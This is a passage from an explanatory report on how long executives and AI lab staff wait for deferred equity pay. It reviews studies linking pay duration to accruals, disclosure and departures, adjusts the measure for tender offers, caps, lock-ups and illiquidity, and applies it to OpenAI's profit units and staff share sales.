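| Shares and options awarded that year, without cash (years) | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| Total pay | $2.2 million | $4.8 million |

The share awards resembled Omar's. More than half took three years to vest in full and a fifth took four. Executives waited an average of about 2.2 years for the shares and options they were granted in a given year. Pay duration is shorter because it also counts cash. The half of executives with the shorter pay durations earned $840,000 on average, about two-thirds of it in cash, and their pay duration averaged 0.42 years. The other half earned $3.6 million on average, about a sixth of it in cash, and their pay duration averaged 2.02 years.

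Chief executives had longer pay durations than their colleagues on the award measure because they received more of each year's pay in shares. On the holdings measure, their durations were shorter than their colleagues' because they had also built up large holdings of vested shares.

Even 1.44 years is short compared with the projects that executives oversee. Gopalan told Olin Business School that these typically last five to ten years, and that executives should ideally be able to sell their shares only when the projects pay off. Average pay duration rose from 1.19 years in 2006 to 1.32 in 2009, but the increase came only from utilities and manufacturers.

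The average pay duration for chief executives ranged from 0.71 years in entertainment to 2.09 in confectionery and soft drinks. Gopalan and colleagues point out that pay durations were long in industries with long-lived assets, such as defence (1.91 years) and coal (1.76). But the two longest averages were in soft drinks and beer, each based on fewer than 30 observations.

Many people blamed short-term pay for the 2008 crisis, so Gopalan expected finance to have one of the shortest pay durations, but he told Olin that it ranked somewhere in the middle. In the 2012 draft, securities trading ranked 11th of 48 industries, based on only 14 observations. Some industries in the ranking may also be mislabeled, since the draft's table has 15 observations for oil and gas and 348 for real estate, an odd mix for the S&P 1500.

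An executive's industry is a poor guide to her pay duration. Industry and year together explained only 14% of the variation between executives, and adding company characteristics such as size and debt raised this to 24%. Of these characteristics, size had the clearest link to pay duration. Executives at a company with $7.8 billion of assets had pay durations about 0.42 years longer than those at a company with $0.7 billion.

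The results mostly fit the predictions of the inventors' model. Pay durations were longer at companies that spent more on research and at those that investors valued highly relative to their assets, both signs of long-lived projects. They were shorter at companies with volatile share prices, sales or cash flows. But these patterns would also appear if boards copied the pay at similar companies, so they do not show that boards were weighing the costs and benefits in the model.

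### Pay duration and reported profit

Gopalan and colleagues looked at accruals to find out whether short pay durations go with short-term behaviour. Suppose a company ships $10 million of goods in December and its customers pay in March. The company records the $10 million as sales this year, before any cash arrives, which makes it an accrual. It must also estimate how much of the money customers will never pay. If the chief executive's team assumes 1% instead of a realistic 3%, this year's profit is $200,000 higher, and next year's is $200,000 lower when the other 2% goes unpaid.

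Outsiders can't see which of a company's accounting estimates were honest, so researchers compare it with similar companies. They use a statistical model to predict its accruals from its size, growth and mix of assets, given its industry and the year. Abnormal accruals are the actual accruals minus the predicted ones. A large positive figure may mean that managers reported future profit early, or that the company is unusual in a way the model misses.

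The study covered 4,745 company-years. After allowing for company size, growth, debt, volatility and other factors, each extra year in a chief executive's pay duration was associated with abnormal accruals that were lower by about 0.2% of the company's assets. At a company with $1 billion of assets, that is about $2 million of profit. The link appeared only in accruals that raised profit.

Gopalan and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) in pay duration was associated with 8% less profit-raising accruals than the average company had. They used a standard deviation of 0.967 years, which is the figure for all executives, but the test covered only chief executives, whose standard deviation was 1.045 years. With that figure, the reduction would be about 9%.

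Both percentages are small compared with the usual differences between companies. The standard deviation of abnormal accruals was 6.4% of assets, about 30 times the change associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in pay duration. An investor therefore could not use pay duration to identify companies that were inflating their profits.

Without the adjustments, executives with above-median pay durations worked at companies with slightly higher abnormal accruals than the rest, the opposite of the adjusted result. The adjusted result could still be right, because companies that offer long pay durations also tend to be larger and faster-growing, and growth raises accruals. But the finding depends on whether the adjustments were the right ones.

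Gopalan and colleagues also tried three ways to rule out the possibility that something else caused both short pay durations and high accruals. A risky company, for example, might have erratic accounts and also avoid deferring pay, because its executives would dislike the uncertainty. Or a chief executive who expected to inflate profits might persuade the board to pay her sooner.

The link tended to be stronger where misleading investors would be easier. It was twice as strong at small companies as at large ones, and it appeared at young companies but not at old ones. It was also clearer where few people traded the shares and where outside directors owned little stock. This fits the idea that managers were inflating profits to raise the share price, although small, young companies also differ from others in many ways.

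They then looked for an instrument, meaning something that affects accruals only by changing pay duration. One they chose was the median pay duration of chief executives in the same city. A board may copy the long pay durations of other companies in its city, but those companies' vesting dates should not affect its own company's accounts. The other was the part of the company's share return that came from movements in the whole market. With these instruments, the estimated effect of short pay duration was larger than in the simple comparison.

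The second instrument, market returns, was weak. The paper describes both instruments as statistically significant, but the estimate for market returns was only about 1.1 times its standard error, and the usual threshold is about two. The test therefore relies mainly on the city comparison. Companies in the same city may also share auditors, investors and business habits, any of which could affect their accounts.

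The third test covered companies that had reported small profits, because managers who want to avoid announcing a loss may push reported profit just above zero. Gopalan and colleagues expected companies with short pay durations to show more signs of this, such as high accruals or low cash flow. They counted any profit up to 5% of assets as small, which includes many ordinary companies. Only the short-duration group showed low cash flow, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

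The evidence fits the claim that short pay durations encourage managers to inflate profits, but does not prove it. Gopalan and colleagues, who invented the measure, seem to have become more cautious. In the 2012 draft they wrote that shorter pay duration "leads to higher accruals", but in the abstract of the published version they say only that longer pay duration is "negatively related" to accruals that raise earnings.

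### What vests this quarter

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, measured the value of a chief executive's shares and options due to vest in a particular quarter, instead of the average wait until pay vests. Boards had set most of the vesting dates years earlier, so the company's current prospects were unlikely to have influenced them. Pay duration depends on this year's awards, which the board may have chosen with those prospects in mind. Across 26,724 quarters from 2006 to 2010, chief executives sold more shares when more vested, and companies' spending on research, buildings and equipment grew more slowly. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, that growth was lower by about $1.8 million a year at a typical company with $856 million of assets. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters, and chief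 executives tended to sell just afterwards. Edmans and colleagues could not tell whether the lost investment would have been worthwhile, but they found no improvement in costs or sales growth to suggest that companies were cutting waste generally.

This approach detects incentives that an average hides. Suppose Omar and Lena each hold 2,000 unvested shares worth $100 each. All of Lena's vest in two years. Half of Omar's vest tomorrow and the other half in four years, so both have an average wait of two years. If the share price falls by 10% this week and recovers next month, Omar loses $10,000 on the shares he sells tomorrow and Lena loses nothing. Omar therefore has a reason to delay bad news until after the sale.

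The award measure can leave out even more. Two chief executives might have the same pay duration this year even though one has $5 million of old shares vesting next month.

### Who leaves, and who reports bad news

Gopalan and colleagues' 2014 study of executive departures from S&P 1500 companies found that chief executives whose pay duration was one standard deviation longer, about a year, were 58% less likely to leave voluntarily in a given year. For other senior executives, the study reports a 150% reduction. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so that figure probably comes from extending a straight-line estimate too far, and only its direction is useful.

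Chief executives with longer pay durations were also 57.5% less likely to be fired, which is a reason to be careful with the 58% figure. Forfeiture can't easily explain the lower rate of dismissals, because the executive, not the board, loses the unvested shares. More likely, boards give long-dated awards to people they already value and want to keep. Those people may also be happier in their jobs, which could explain part of the link between pay duration and resignations.

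Gopalan, Huang and Maharjan addressed this by looking at years in which a large award, made more than two years earlier, vested. The vesting shortened the executive's pay duration on a date the board had chosen long before, so the change depended little on how much the board currently valued her. Executives were more likely to leave in those years, and the estimated effect was larger than in the simple comparison. However, a large award that vests also makes an executive richer, so she might leave because she can now afford to, not only because she has less unvested pay to lose.

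The same study found that poor share returns led boards to fire chief executives with short pay durations, but not those with long ones. Long deferral may protect executives who take on slow projects, or it may protect those who perform badly. The link between long pay duration and fewer dismissals was stronger at companies with more independent boards, which suggests that friendly directors were not the main reason for it.

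Cheng, Cho and Kim (2017), in *Managers' Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that managers with longer pay durations were more likely to forecast disappointing earnings, and that these forecasts were more accurate. They studied 7,536 company-years in which managers could have published an earnings forecast below what analysts expected. Managers published at least one such forecast in 35% of those company-years. An increase in pay duration from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the sample, roughly from 0.8 to 2.1 years, raised the chance of such a forecast by 9.7 percentage points.

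Cheng and colleagues suggest that managers with longer pay durations have less to fear from a temporary fall in the share price, because they are not about to sell. The link was stronger at companies where lawsuits were less likely and boards were less independent, so managers had less outside pressure to disclose. But these managers also issued more good-news forecasts, so some of the effect may reflect a greater willingness to publish forecasts of any kind.

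A test of changes within the same company gave weaker support. When pay duration rose from one year to the next, the chance of a bad-news forecast tended to rise too, but a result at least that strong would appear about 8% of the time if there were no link. That is above the usual 5% limit, even with the more lenient version of the test, which counts only results in the expected direction.

In conference slides titled *Managers' Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures*, the accounting scholar Raffi Indjejikian (2018) asked what the 35% in the main result should be compared with, since nobody knows how often companies had bad news to report. He also asked whether severance pay, "a parachute rather than a handcuff", might have the same effect. A chief executive who would receive a large payment if fired has less reason to hide bad news, even if all her other pay is immediate. Laux's model implies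 a similar remedy that uses vested options instead of cash.

### Debt, social responsibility and long-run returns

Other researchers have linked pay duration to decisions whose benefits take longer to arrive. *Horizon to Sustainability* (Fu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,144 large and medium-sized American companies from 1998 to 2018. Their chief executives had an average pay duration of 1.76 years, compared with 1.44 in the inventors' sample, which also included smaller companies. The study measured social responsibility with a commercial rating that counts a company's strengths, such as good treatment of employees, and subtracts its problems, such as pollution.

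An increase of one standard deviation in pay duration was associated with a rise of 0.13 in this score, equivalent to about one company in eight gaining one strength or losing one problem. The rise is 14% of the average score of 0.905, but that percentage is misleading because the average is a small difference between two larger numbers, about 2.5 strengths and 1.6 problems.

Fu and colleagues argue that social responsibility works partly as insurance for a company's reputation, which matters more to an executive who cannot sell her shares for years. In support, they found that the link between pay duration and social responsibility grew stronger among oil, mining and similar companies after the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which damaged the whole industry's reputation.

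They also used a change in accounting rules, FAS 123-R, that made companies count unvested options as an expense. Many companies avoided the charge by letting options vest early in 2005 and 2006, which shortened executives' horizons for reasons that had little to do with social responsibility. The results pointed the same way, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests is perfect and that they may not have settled the question of cause.

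The same rule change appears in *Duration of executive compensation and maturity structure of corporate debt* (2022), which reports that companies whose chief executives have longer pay durations borrow for shorter periods. The explanation given is that these companies invest more in projects such as research, which outsiders find hard to judge, and short loans let lenders reassess the company more often.

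*CEO incentive alignment* (2022) found higher shareholder returns and faster growth in return on assets at companies that tied their chief executives' pay to longer horizons. But successful companies can more easily persuade executives to accept deferred pay, so the good performance could be the cause of the longer horizons rather than the result.

*Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon* (Shackleton, Yao and Zuo, 2025) examines how the investment horizons of company insiders relate to social responsibility. An earlier draft reported a positive effect, which was stronger when the insiders also had long-term pay contracts. This suggests that pay duration is only one part of a person's horizon.

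### From executives to lab researchers

These studies cover chief executives and, at most, a few of their most senior colleagues. A researcher at an AI lab does not estimate unpaid bills, publish earnings forecasts or decide how long the company borrows for. The findings about accruals and debt may apply to the people who run a listed lab, but they provide almost no information about its research staff.

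The evidence on resignations applies best to AI lab staff, because a researcher who resigns forfeits unvested shares, as an executive does. The effect may differ in size, though. If Omar leaves after two years, a rival can make up for his $100,000 loss by offering him the same amount in its own shares. Gopalan, Huang and Maharjan note that anyone who hires an executive away has to compensate her for the pay she forfeits. If rivals are willing to do this, long vesting makes poaching more expensive but doesn't necessarily keep people in their jobs.

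The findings on investment apply more loosely to researchers at AI labs. A researcher can't cut the company's research budget, but she can choose between a quick improvement that will appear in the next release and a slow search for rare failures. Shares that are about to vest might lead her to choose the quick improvement. The effect is probably weaker than for a chief executive, because one researcher can seldom move the share price. Her manager's deadlines and her hopes of promotion may matter more than her vesting dates.

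When a chief executive lowers an earnings forecast, the share price can fall within minutes, but a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw usually tells her manager, and the price changes only if the finding becomes public. The evidence on disclosure is therefore more relevant to the senior people who decide whether to publish the finding or delay a release than to researchers. It is indirect even for those senior people, because Cheng and colleagues studied profit forecasts, not safety reports.

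Omar's pay duration of 1.25 years is almost the same as the 1.22-year average for executives. If he works at a private lab, though, his wait is at least 1.25 years.

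## Adjusting the measure for shares that cannot be sold

To measure Omar's wait at a private company, the calculation replaces each instalment's vesting date with its access date, the later of vesting and the first permitted sale. If staff can sell only on certain days, it is the first such day on or after vesting. The formula otherwise stays the same:

Access-adjusted duration = Σ (Valueᵢ × aᵢ) ÷ [Cash + Σ Valueᵢ]

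Here aᵢ is the access date of instalment i, in years. Cash still counts as zero. Nobody can sell shares before they vest, so the adjusted figure is at least as long as ordinary pay duration.

Omar waits 2.5 years on average if he can sell each of his four yearly instalments as it vests. The award is half of his package, so his duration is half of his average wait, even if the company adds restrictions that lengthen that wait.

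### Minimum holding periods

If Omar's company bars staff from selling shares until two years after the award, the rule delays only his first instalment, from year one to year two, and his average wait rises to 2.75 years. If the two years run from each vesting date instead, as in FCLTGlobal's access period, every instalment moves back by two years and the average rises to 4.5 years. A job offer that mentions only "a two-year holding period" could mean either.

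Some holding periods have no fixed end. Under *Remuneration Principles* (2022), a set of British guidelines on directors' pay, executive directors should keep a significant shareholding for at least two years after they leave the company. The access date for those shares therefore depends on when the director leaves. If she expects to leave at the end of year six, the access date is the end of year eight, no matter how early the shares vested.

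### Yearly tender offers

Now suppose there is no holding period, but Omar's company is private and holds a tender offer every year, six months after his shares vest. He can sell his instalments after 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 years, an average of 3 years. The timing of the offers matters about as much as their frequency. If each offer came on the day his shares vested, the average would be 2.5 years. If each came the day before, he would have to wait almost a year for the next one, and the average would be nearly 3.5 years.

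Companies seldom promise these dates, so the calculation uses an average of the possible access dates, weighted by probability. If Omar's company has a 50% chance of holding an offer in any given year, each instalment has a 50% chance of a six-month delay after vesting, a 25% chance of an eighteen-month delay, and so on. The expected delay is 1.5 years, which makes the average wait 4 years.

At most startups, even 50% would be optimistic. Carta, which manages share records and runs tender offers for startups, had between 900,000 and 1 million employees on its platform in 2025. Walker (2026, *Startup Tender Offers Hit Record 16K Employees in 2025*) counted 16,538 people who sold shares in a tender offer that year, about a fifth of them former employees. That was a record, but it equals less than 2% of the number of employees on the platform.

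### Caps on how much one person may sell

A tender offer may let Omar sell only part of his vested equity. Carta's *Tender offers are helping fill the gap left by venture capital's IPO lull* reports that the median cap on what each employee can sell is 25% of their shares when the company is the buyer and 20% when outside investors are.

If offers are yearly and Omar can sell at most 25% of the vested shares he still owns in each one, he could sell 125 of his first 500 shares after 1.5 years. A year later he would own 875 vested shares and could sell 219 of them. He would still own about 240 shares after nine offers, and would never sell all of them. With yearly offers, a cap of c adds an average of (1 − c)/c years to the wait. A 25% cap adds three years, which doubles Omar's average wait from 3 years to 6. With a 20% cap, it would be 7 years.

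The wording of the cap makes a large difference. If the 25% applied to all shares that had ever vested, including those already sold, he could sell his last share after 6.5 years, and his average wait would be about 4.4 years. A cap in dollars would probably not affect him. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026) puts the limit in OpenAI's October 2025 sale at $30 million a person.

### RSUs that wait for a listing, and lock-ups

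Suppose instead that Omar's RSUs vest only once he has worked the required time and the company has listed on a stock exchange. He then has nothing to sell at a tender offer unless the company waives the listing condition. If the company lists at the end of year three, he gets three instalments that day and the fourth a year later, so his average wait is 3.25 years. If it lists at the end of year five, he gets all four instalments then.

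If the company listed at that later date, with no tender offers or lock-up, RSUs that vest with time alone would have an access-adjusted wait of 5 years, the same as the other award.

When the listing date is uncertain, the calculation has to find the wait under each possible date and then average the waits. Suppose the company is equally likely to list at the end of year one or year five. Omar's average wait is 2.5 years if it lists in year one and 5 years if it lists in year five, so his expected wait is 3.75 years. Using the average listing date, year three, would give only 3.25 years. That is too low because an early listing can't bring forward shares he hasn't yet earned, so it shortens his wait by less than a late listing lengthens it.

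The company may also never list. RSUs can expire, and although NASPP's *Juice out of the Squeeze* notes that private companies sometimes hold sales just for options or RSUs that are about to expire, Omar's company may not. A sale that never happens has no waiting time to include in the average. A workable approach is to average the waits only over outcomes in which Omar can eventually sell, and to reduce the value of the award by the chance that he can't.

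A lock-up delays only the shares that vest before it ends. If the company lists at the end of year three with a 180-day lock-up, Omar can sell three instalments after 3.5 years and the last after 4, an average of about 3.6 years. Some lock-ups last much longer. Kahl, Liu and Longstaff (2002) mention in *Paper Millionaires* that Morgan Stanley agreed to a two-year lock-up when it listed. A lock-up that long would delay all of Omar's shares until the end of year five.

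A listing can also shorten the wait by ending a cap on sales. Suppose the company holds yearly offers with a 25% cap, lists at the end of year five and has a 180-day lock-up. Omar sells about 975 shares in four offers and the other 1,025 when the lock-up ends, and his average wait falls from 6 years to about 4.5.

| Terms | Access dates of the four instalments (years) | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
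| Saleable on vesting | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 |
| No sales for two years after the award | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 |
| No sales for two years after each vesting date | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.50 |
| Yearly tender offers, six months after vesting | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.00 |
| The same offers, with a 50% chance each year | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 (expected) | 4.00 |
| Yearly offers, 25% cap, no listing | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 (average) | 6.00 |
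| Yearly offers, 25% cap, listing at end of year five, 180-day lock-up | 3.6, 4.2, 4.8, 5.3 (average) | 4.46 |
| Listing at end of year three, no offers | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.25 |
| The same listing with a 180-day lock-up | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4 | 3.63 |

### The chance of leaving first

The calculation so far assumes that Omar stays for all four years. Suppose instead that 15% of employees leave each year and that he is as likely to leave as his colleagues. His chance of still being there is 85% when the first instalment vests, then 72%, 61% and 52% for the later ones. Weighting each instalment by these chances reduces the average wait for an award he can sell on vesting from 2.5 years to 2.3, because he is most likely to lose the last instalments.

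The full formula therefore needs one more term:

Access-adjusted duration = Σ (Valueᵢ × pᵢ × E[aᵢ]) ÷ [Cash + Σ (Valueᵢ × pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the chance that he stays until instalment i vests, and E[aᵢ] is its expected access date if he does. The chance of leaving also reduces the weight of the whole award. On average he will receive only 68% of his 2,000 shares, worth about $135,000, so his pay duration falls by more than the average wait does, from 1.25 years to 0.93.

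Lena's 2,000 shares all vest after four years, so the chance of leaving doesn't change her average wait. But the average wait doesn't reflect that she has only a 52% chance of receiving anything.

The relevant chance is usually the chance that someone stays until an instalment vests, rather than until its access date, because people who leave keep their vested shares. But they may lose the opportunity to sell them. In the median buyback that Carta ran, former employees could not sell any shares. If Omar resigned just after his second instalment vested, he might have to wait for a listing to sell those 500 shares, while colleagues who stayed could sell theirs six months later. A company that excludes former staff from its tender offers gives people a reason to stay even after their shares have vested. Walker says that executives used to worry that tender offers would prompt staff to leave,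 but that the offers now seem to be a major way of keeping them.

A forecast of when staff will get their money should include the chance that they leave, but a measure of what Omar would lose by resigning should not, because it already assumes that he resigns. The original 1.22-year average for pay duration counts every award in full, so any figure compared with it should do the same.

### Which price to use

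Each instalment can be valued as of the day of the award or as of now. At an AI company, the two values can differ widely within months. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), Anthropic was preparing a staff share sale in February at a valuation of at least $350 billion. In May, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Part of the increase came from new investment, but the share price probably more than doubled.

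A higher share price has two opposite effects on the duration. It lengthens the duration by making shares a larger part of the package relative to cash, and shortens it by giving more weight to older awards, which contain more shares and have less time left to vest.

Suppose Omar also received 10,000 shares three years ago, when the price was $20 and they were worth $200,000. The last 2,500 vest a year from now. At award-date prices, the old shares still to vest are worth $50,000 and this year's award is worth $200,000, so the average wait until vesting is 2.2 years. At today's price of $100, those old shares are worth $250,000, and the average wait is 1.67 years.

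Award-date values are better for comparing job offers, or for comparing a lab with the companies in the earlier studies, because they reflect what the employer agreed to pay. Current values are better for measuring what someone has at stake today. It is a mistake to combine the two, for example by adding this year's salary to the current value of an old award and calling the total this year's pay.

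The latest price may be too high. Carta's *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high* (2026) reports that at least a quarter of the tender offers held a year or more after a company's last funding round were priced 10% or more below that round's price.

### What unsaleable shares are worth to their owner

Even an accurate market price may overstate what the shares are worth to Omar, because he can't sell them to spread his risk and his salary depends on the same company. An outside investor can own a little of many companies, so one failure does not matter much to her.

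Kahl and colleagues estimated this cost by modelling a person who owns shares she cannot sell for a set number of years, but who can invest the rest of her money as she likes and choose how much to spend each year. They calculated the price at which she would be equally happy to sell the shares today or keep them until the restriction ends. The table shows the results for a moderately cautious person whose shares move with the stock market and have a volatility of 60% a year.

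| Locked shares as a portion of her wealth | Value of $1 of shares locked for 1 year | Locked for 2 years | Locked for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.96 | $0.92 | $0.76 |
| 50% | $0.85 | $0.73 | $0.45 |
| 90% | $0.74 | $0.51 | $0.17 |

Shares that cannot be sold are worth less to their holder the longer she must wait, and much less if she owns little else. For a holder with half of her wealth locked up for five years, Kahl and colleagues estimated values from 30 to 82 cents on the dollar across the cases they considered, depending on how cautious she is and how risky the shares are. She would also spend 63% to 85% of what she would if she could sell. In the model she can borrow against the shares but never chooses to, because they might become worthless before she can sell them.

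*Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (Hall and Murphy, 2000) found a similar gap for options by calculating how much cash an executive would accept in place of an option she cannot sell. For a ten-year option that cost the company $16.55, a moderately cautious executive with half of her wealth in company stock would accept about $10.50. A more cautious one with two-thirds of her wealth in company stock would accept $3.50. Employees in the 1995 bonus plan at EKCO, an American company, could exchange $100 of cash for $130 of restricted stock or $250 of options.

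Hall and Murphy conclude in *The Trouble with Stock Options* that options often cost a company more than they are worth to cautious workers, including non-executives, who have too much of their wealth in one place.

Market prices also show a large discount. *Discounts on Restricted Stock* (Silber, 1991) compared shares that investors could not resell for two years with ordinary shares in the same companies. The restricted shares sold at an average discount of 35%, according to Kahl and colleagues. The buyers chose to accept the restriction, so the cost to an employee with no choice could be higher.

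These figures don't apply directly to AI labs. Kahl and colleagues assume the locked shares earn no more than a fair return for their market risk, so a person free to sell would not want any extra shares in her own company. An engineer who expects her company to grow tenfold would disagree, and may value the shares at more than their market price.

The discount affects pay duration by changing the weights. Suppose Omar has $200,000 in savings and an award of shares with a market value of $200,000, which he cannot sell until year five. At market prices, his access-adjusted duration is 2.5 years. If each dollar of shares is worth only 45 cents to him, the award is worth $90,000 and his duration is 1.55 years. The lockup makes him wait longer, but it also makes the shares a smaller part of what he thinks he earns. An outsider rarely knows an employee's savings or tolerance for risk, so it is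 usually best to calculate duration at market prices and mention the likely discount separately.

### Staff who choose not to sell

One objection to access dates is that people often keep shares they are allowed to sell. In the second quarter of 2026, a median of 57.9% of eligible sellers took part in Carta's tender offers, so at a typical company about four in ten sold nothing. onvista's *Anthropic beendet Verkaufsrunde* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that investors had hoped to buy $6 billion of shares in Anthropic's spring sale but got fewer than they wanted, apparently because staff preferred to keep more of their shares until the listing.

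The access date is therefore the earliest date someone could get her money, and she may get it much later. Suppose Omar has yearly offers with no cap, sells half of each instalment at the first opportunity and keeps the rest until year eight. His average wait is then 5.5 years, compared with 3 if he sold everything at the first opportunity.

Access dates still matter, because someone who keeps her shares by choice can change her mind. If Omar finds a serious flaw in a product and doubts that the company will fix it, he can sell at the next offer, before the news is public, unless he is locked in until year five. A researcher studying when staff sell needs their sales records, but an employer designing an award can control only the earliest date staff can sell.

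### Locked in is not the same as long-term

Another objection is that being unable to sell for five years makes people care about the share price on the day they can sell, not about year ten. Kahl and colleagues add that people whose wealth is locked up in one company may try to reduce their own risk at the owners' expense. For example, managers may buy unrelated businesses just to make the company safer. Insiders may also take the company public earlier than would be best for society so that they can sell.

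A company that hasn't yet listed may have, by accident, the same access-adjusted duration as one that chose a long horizon for its staff by setting a five-year vesting schedule. Staff at the unlisted company can press for an earlier listing in a way that staff can't press for earlier vesting. Access-adjusted duration also measures only the financial incentive, and many people care about what happens in ten years without owning any shares.

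Lock-ups also give many people the same access date. Suppose a private company has never held a tender offer, and 2,000 employees can first sell their vested shares when its lock-up ends. Three years before that date, they all have a three-year horizon for those shares, but a month before it they all have a one-month horizon, including the managers who decide whether to delay a product or announce a problem. At a listed company with ordinary vesting, people who joined at different times would have different dates, and some would always have years left to wait.

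## OpenAI: profit units and company-run share sales

OpenAI has not listed on a stock exchange, so its staff have been able to turn their equity into cash only at sales that the company arranged or approved. Estimates of their access dates rely mostly on news reports, several of which cite one or two unnamed people. The two documents from OpenAI itself are a 2023 legal agreement that set the terms of staff equity and a public statement about its restructuring in October 2025.

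### What a profit participation unit was

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Until the restructuring, investors and staff owned rights to part of the subsidiary's future profits, not ordinary shares in it. Staff held these rights as PPUs. Raines explains in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* why the difference matters at a company that loses money. Shares in an unprofitable company can still pay off if it lists or a bigger company buys it, but a claim on profits that never arrive is worth only what somebody else will pay for it.

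OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) warns on its first page that the company "may never make a profit" and may spend all its cash on research instead of paying its unit holders.

Raines adds that OpenAI capped the returns of both investors and staff. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times the money they invested, and later investors negotiated their own, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that pieces the terms together from company statements and press reports. The post does not establish how staff equity worked. Suppose Omar's units were worth $200,000 when OpenAI awarded them and were capped at ten times that. If the company's value then rose twentyfold, his units would be worth $2 million instead of $4 million, and he would have nothing more to gain by keeping them. Pay duration would not reflect the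 cap, because it uses the units' value on the day of the award.

Under the 2023 agreement, a quarter of an award normally vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three, which gives an average wait of 2.16 years. OpenAI could agree a different schedule with any recipient.

Holders of vested units still needed the company's consent to transfer them, and the agreement prohibited trading them on an established securities market. They could sell in a tender offer, but OpenAI decided when to hold one, who could take part, how many units they could sell, and at what price.

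Staff also had to wait two years before selling, but reports differ on when the two years began. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, wrote that the company must have issued the equity more than two years earlier. *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report on a later sale, says staff had held their shares for at least two years, which could also mean two years after vesting. If the two years start at the award, the units that vest during that time all become saleable at the end of year two, and the average wait rises from 2.16 years to 2.52. If they start at each vesting date, the average is 4.16 years. The calculations below count from the award because Goldman's wording is more specific, although it comes from a single unnamed source who called the units RSUs.

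### Six sales in five years

OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, according to *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (CNBC, 2024), which drew on an internal company document about them. It has held three more since.

| Sale | Amount sold | Company valuation | Limit per person | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
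| April–June 2023 | Not reported | $27 billion | Not reported | Investors |
| November 2023–March 2024 | Not reported | $86 billion | Not reported | Led by Thrive Capital |
| November–December 2024 | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion | $10 million | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $30 million | Investors |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Not reported | OpenAI |

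The valuations for the second and third sales come from The Information and from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists the last three sales with their totals, drawing on Bloomberg and CNBC. Goldman's figure of up to $1.6 billion for the late-2024 sale dates from when staff were still deciding how much to sell. CNBC found that in at least two of the first three sales, current employees could sell up to $10 million and former employees only up to $2 million.

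Wilson's count of at least eight sales is higher than this one, possibly because OpenAI used to run separate sales for former employees.

Almost two years passed between the first sale and the second. Since February 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the third was complete, OpenAI has held one about every ten months. It told staff that it would try to hold roughly one a year, depending on how the company and the market were doing. Bloomberg noted that the third sale had been delayed from the year before. If the ten-month interval continued, the average wait between an instalment and the next sale would be about five months.

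The two-year rule excluded most of OpenAI's fast-growing workforce. In late 2024 the company had more than 2,000 employees, but only about 400 current and former employees qualified to sell. Together they held about $2 billion of saleable equity, an average of $5 million each, so the $10 million limit probably did not affect most of them.

The limit mattered much more for people with large holdings. When OpenAI raised it to $30 million in October 2025, reportedly because investors asked for more shares, about 75 people sold the maximum. They made up roughly an eighth of the 600 or more sellers and received about a third of the money. The others received about $8 million each on average. At the $30 million limit, someone with $300 million of vested equity would need ten sales to sell it all, and with one sale every ten months, the last would come seven and a half years after the first. OpenAI's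 president, Greg Brockman, said in court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, which would take about a thousand sales.

Many staff sold less than they were allowed to. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had allowed sales of more than $10 billion in October 2025, so staff sold less than two-thirds of that.

In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares itself instead of finding investors to buy them, as two unnamed people confirmed in Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. It paid the same price as investors had in March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion. A company that buys its own shares can hold a sale without finding outside buyers, but it must be willing to spend the cash.

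### Three horizons for the same unit

Suppose OpenAI awarded Omar PPUs on 1 August 2022 on the usual schedule, and that they made up half of his pay for the year. By December 2024 he had received 28 of his 48 monthly portions, all old enough to sell. Ten more had vested by October 2025 and the last ten by August 2026. If he sold everything he could at each sale, his average wait to sell was 2.9 years, nine months longer than his average wait to vest.

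The units were also a claim on profits, and he could in principle have kept them until OpenAI paid those out, though nobody knew when that would be. If OpenAI had made ten equal annual payments, at the end of each year from 2035 to 2044, his average wait would have been about 18 years. Discounting the payments at 10% a year, as in Macaulay's bond formula, reduces that only to about 17.

| Date used | Average wait for the units (years) | Duration if the units are half of pay (years) |
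|---|---|---|
| Vesting | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| First sale at which Omar could sell each unit | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Payment of profits, 2035–44 | 17.9 | 9.0 |

The 18-year figure is misleading for someone who can sell their profit units. A share in a listed company is also a claim on profits that may be decades away, but researchers count it as available at vesting because its owner can sell it. Likewise, if Omar expects to sell his units in October, he cares about the price in October. OpenAI's profits in 2040 matter to him only as far as they affect what SoftBank or Thrive will pay.

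Sale dates also create some arbitrary differences between colleagues. If OpenAI had awarded Omar's units on 1 January 2023 instead, they would have been eight days short of two years old when the December 2024 sale closed. Omar's first chance to sell would have come in October 2025, two years and nine months after the award.

This assumes that the company let him take part in its share sales. Someone it excluded would have been paid only when the company distributed profits.

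### The dispute over exit agreements

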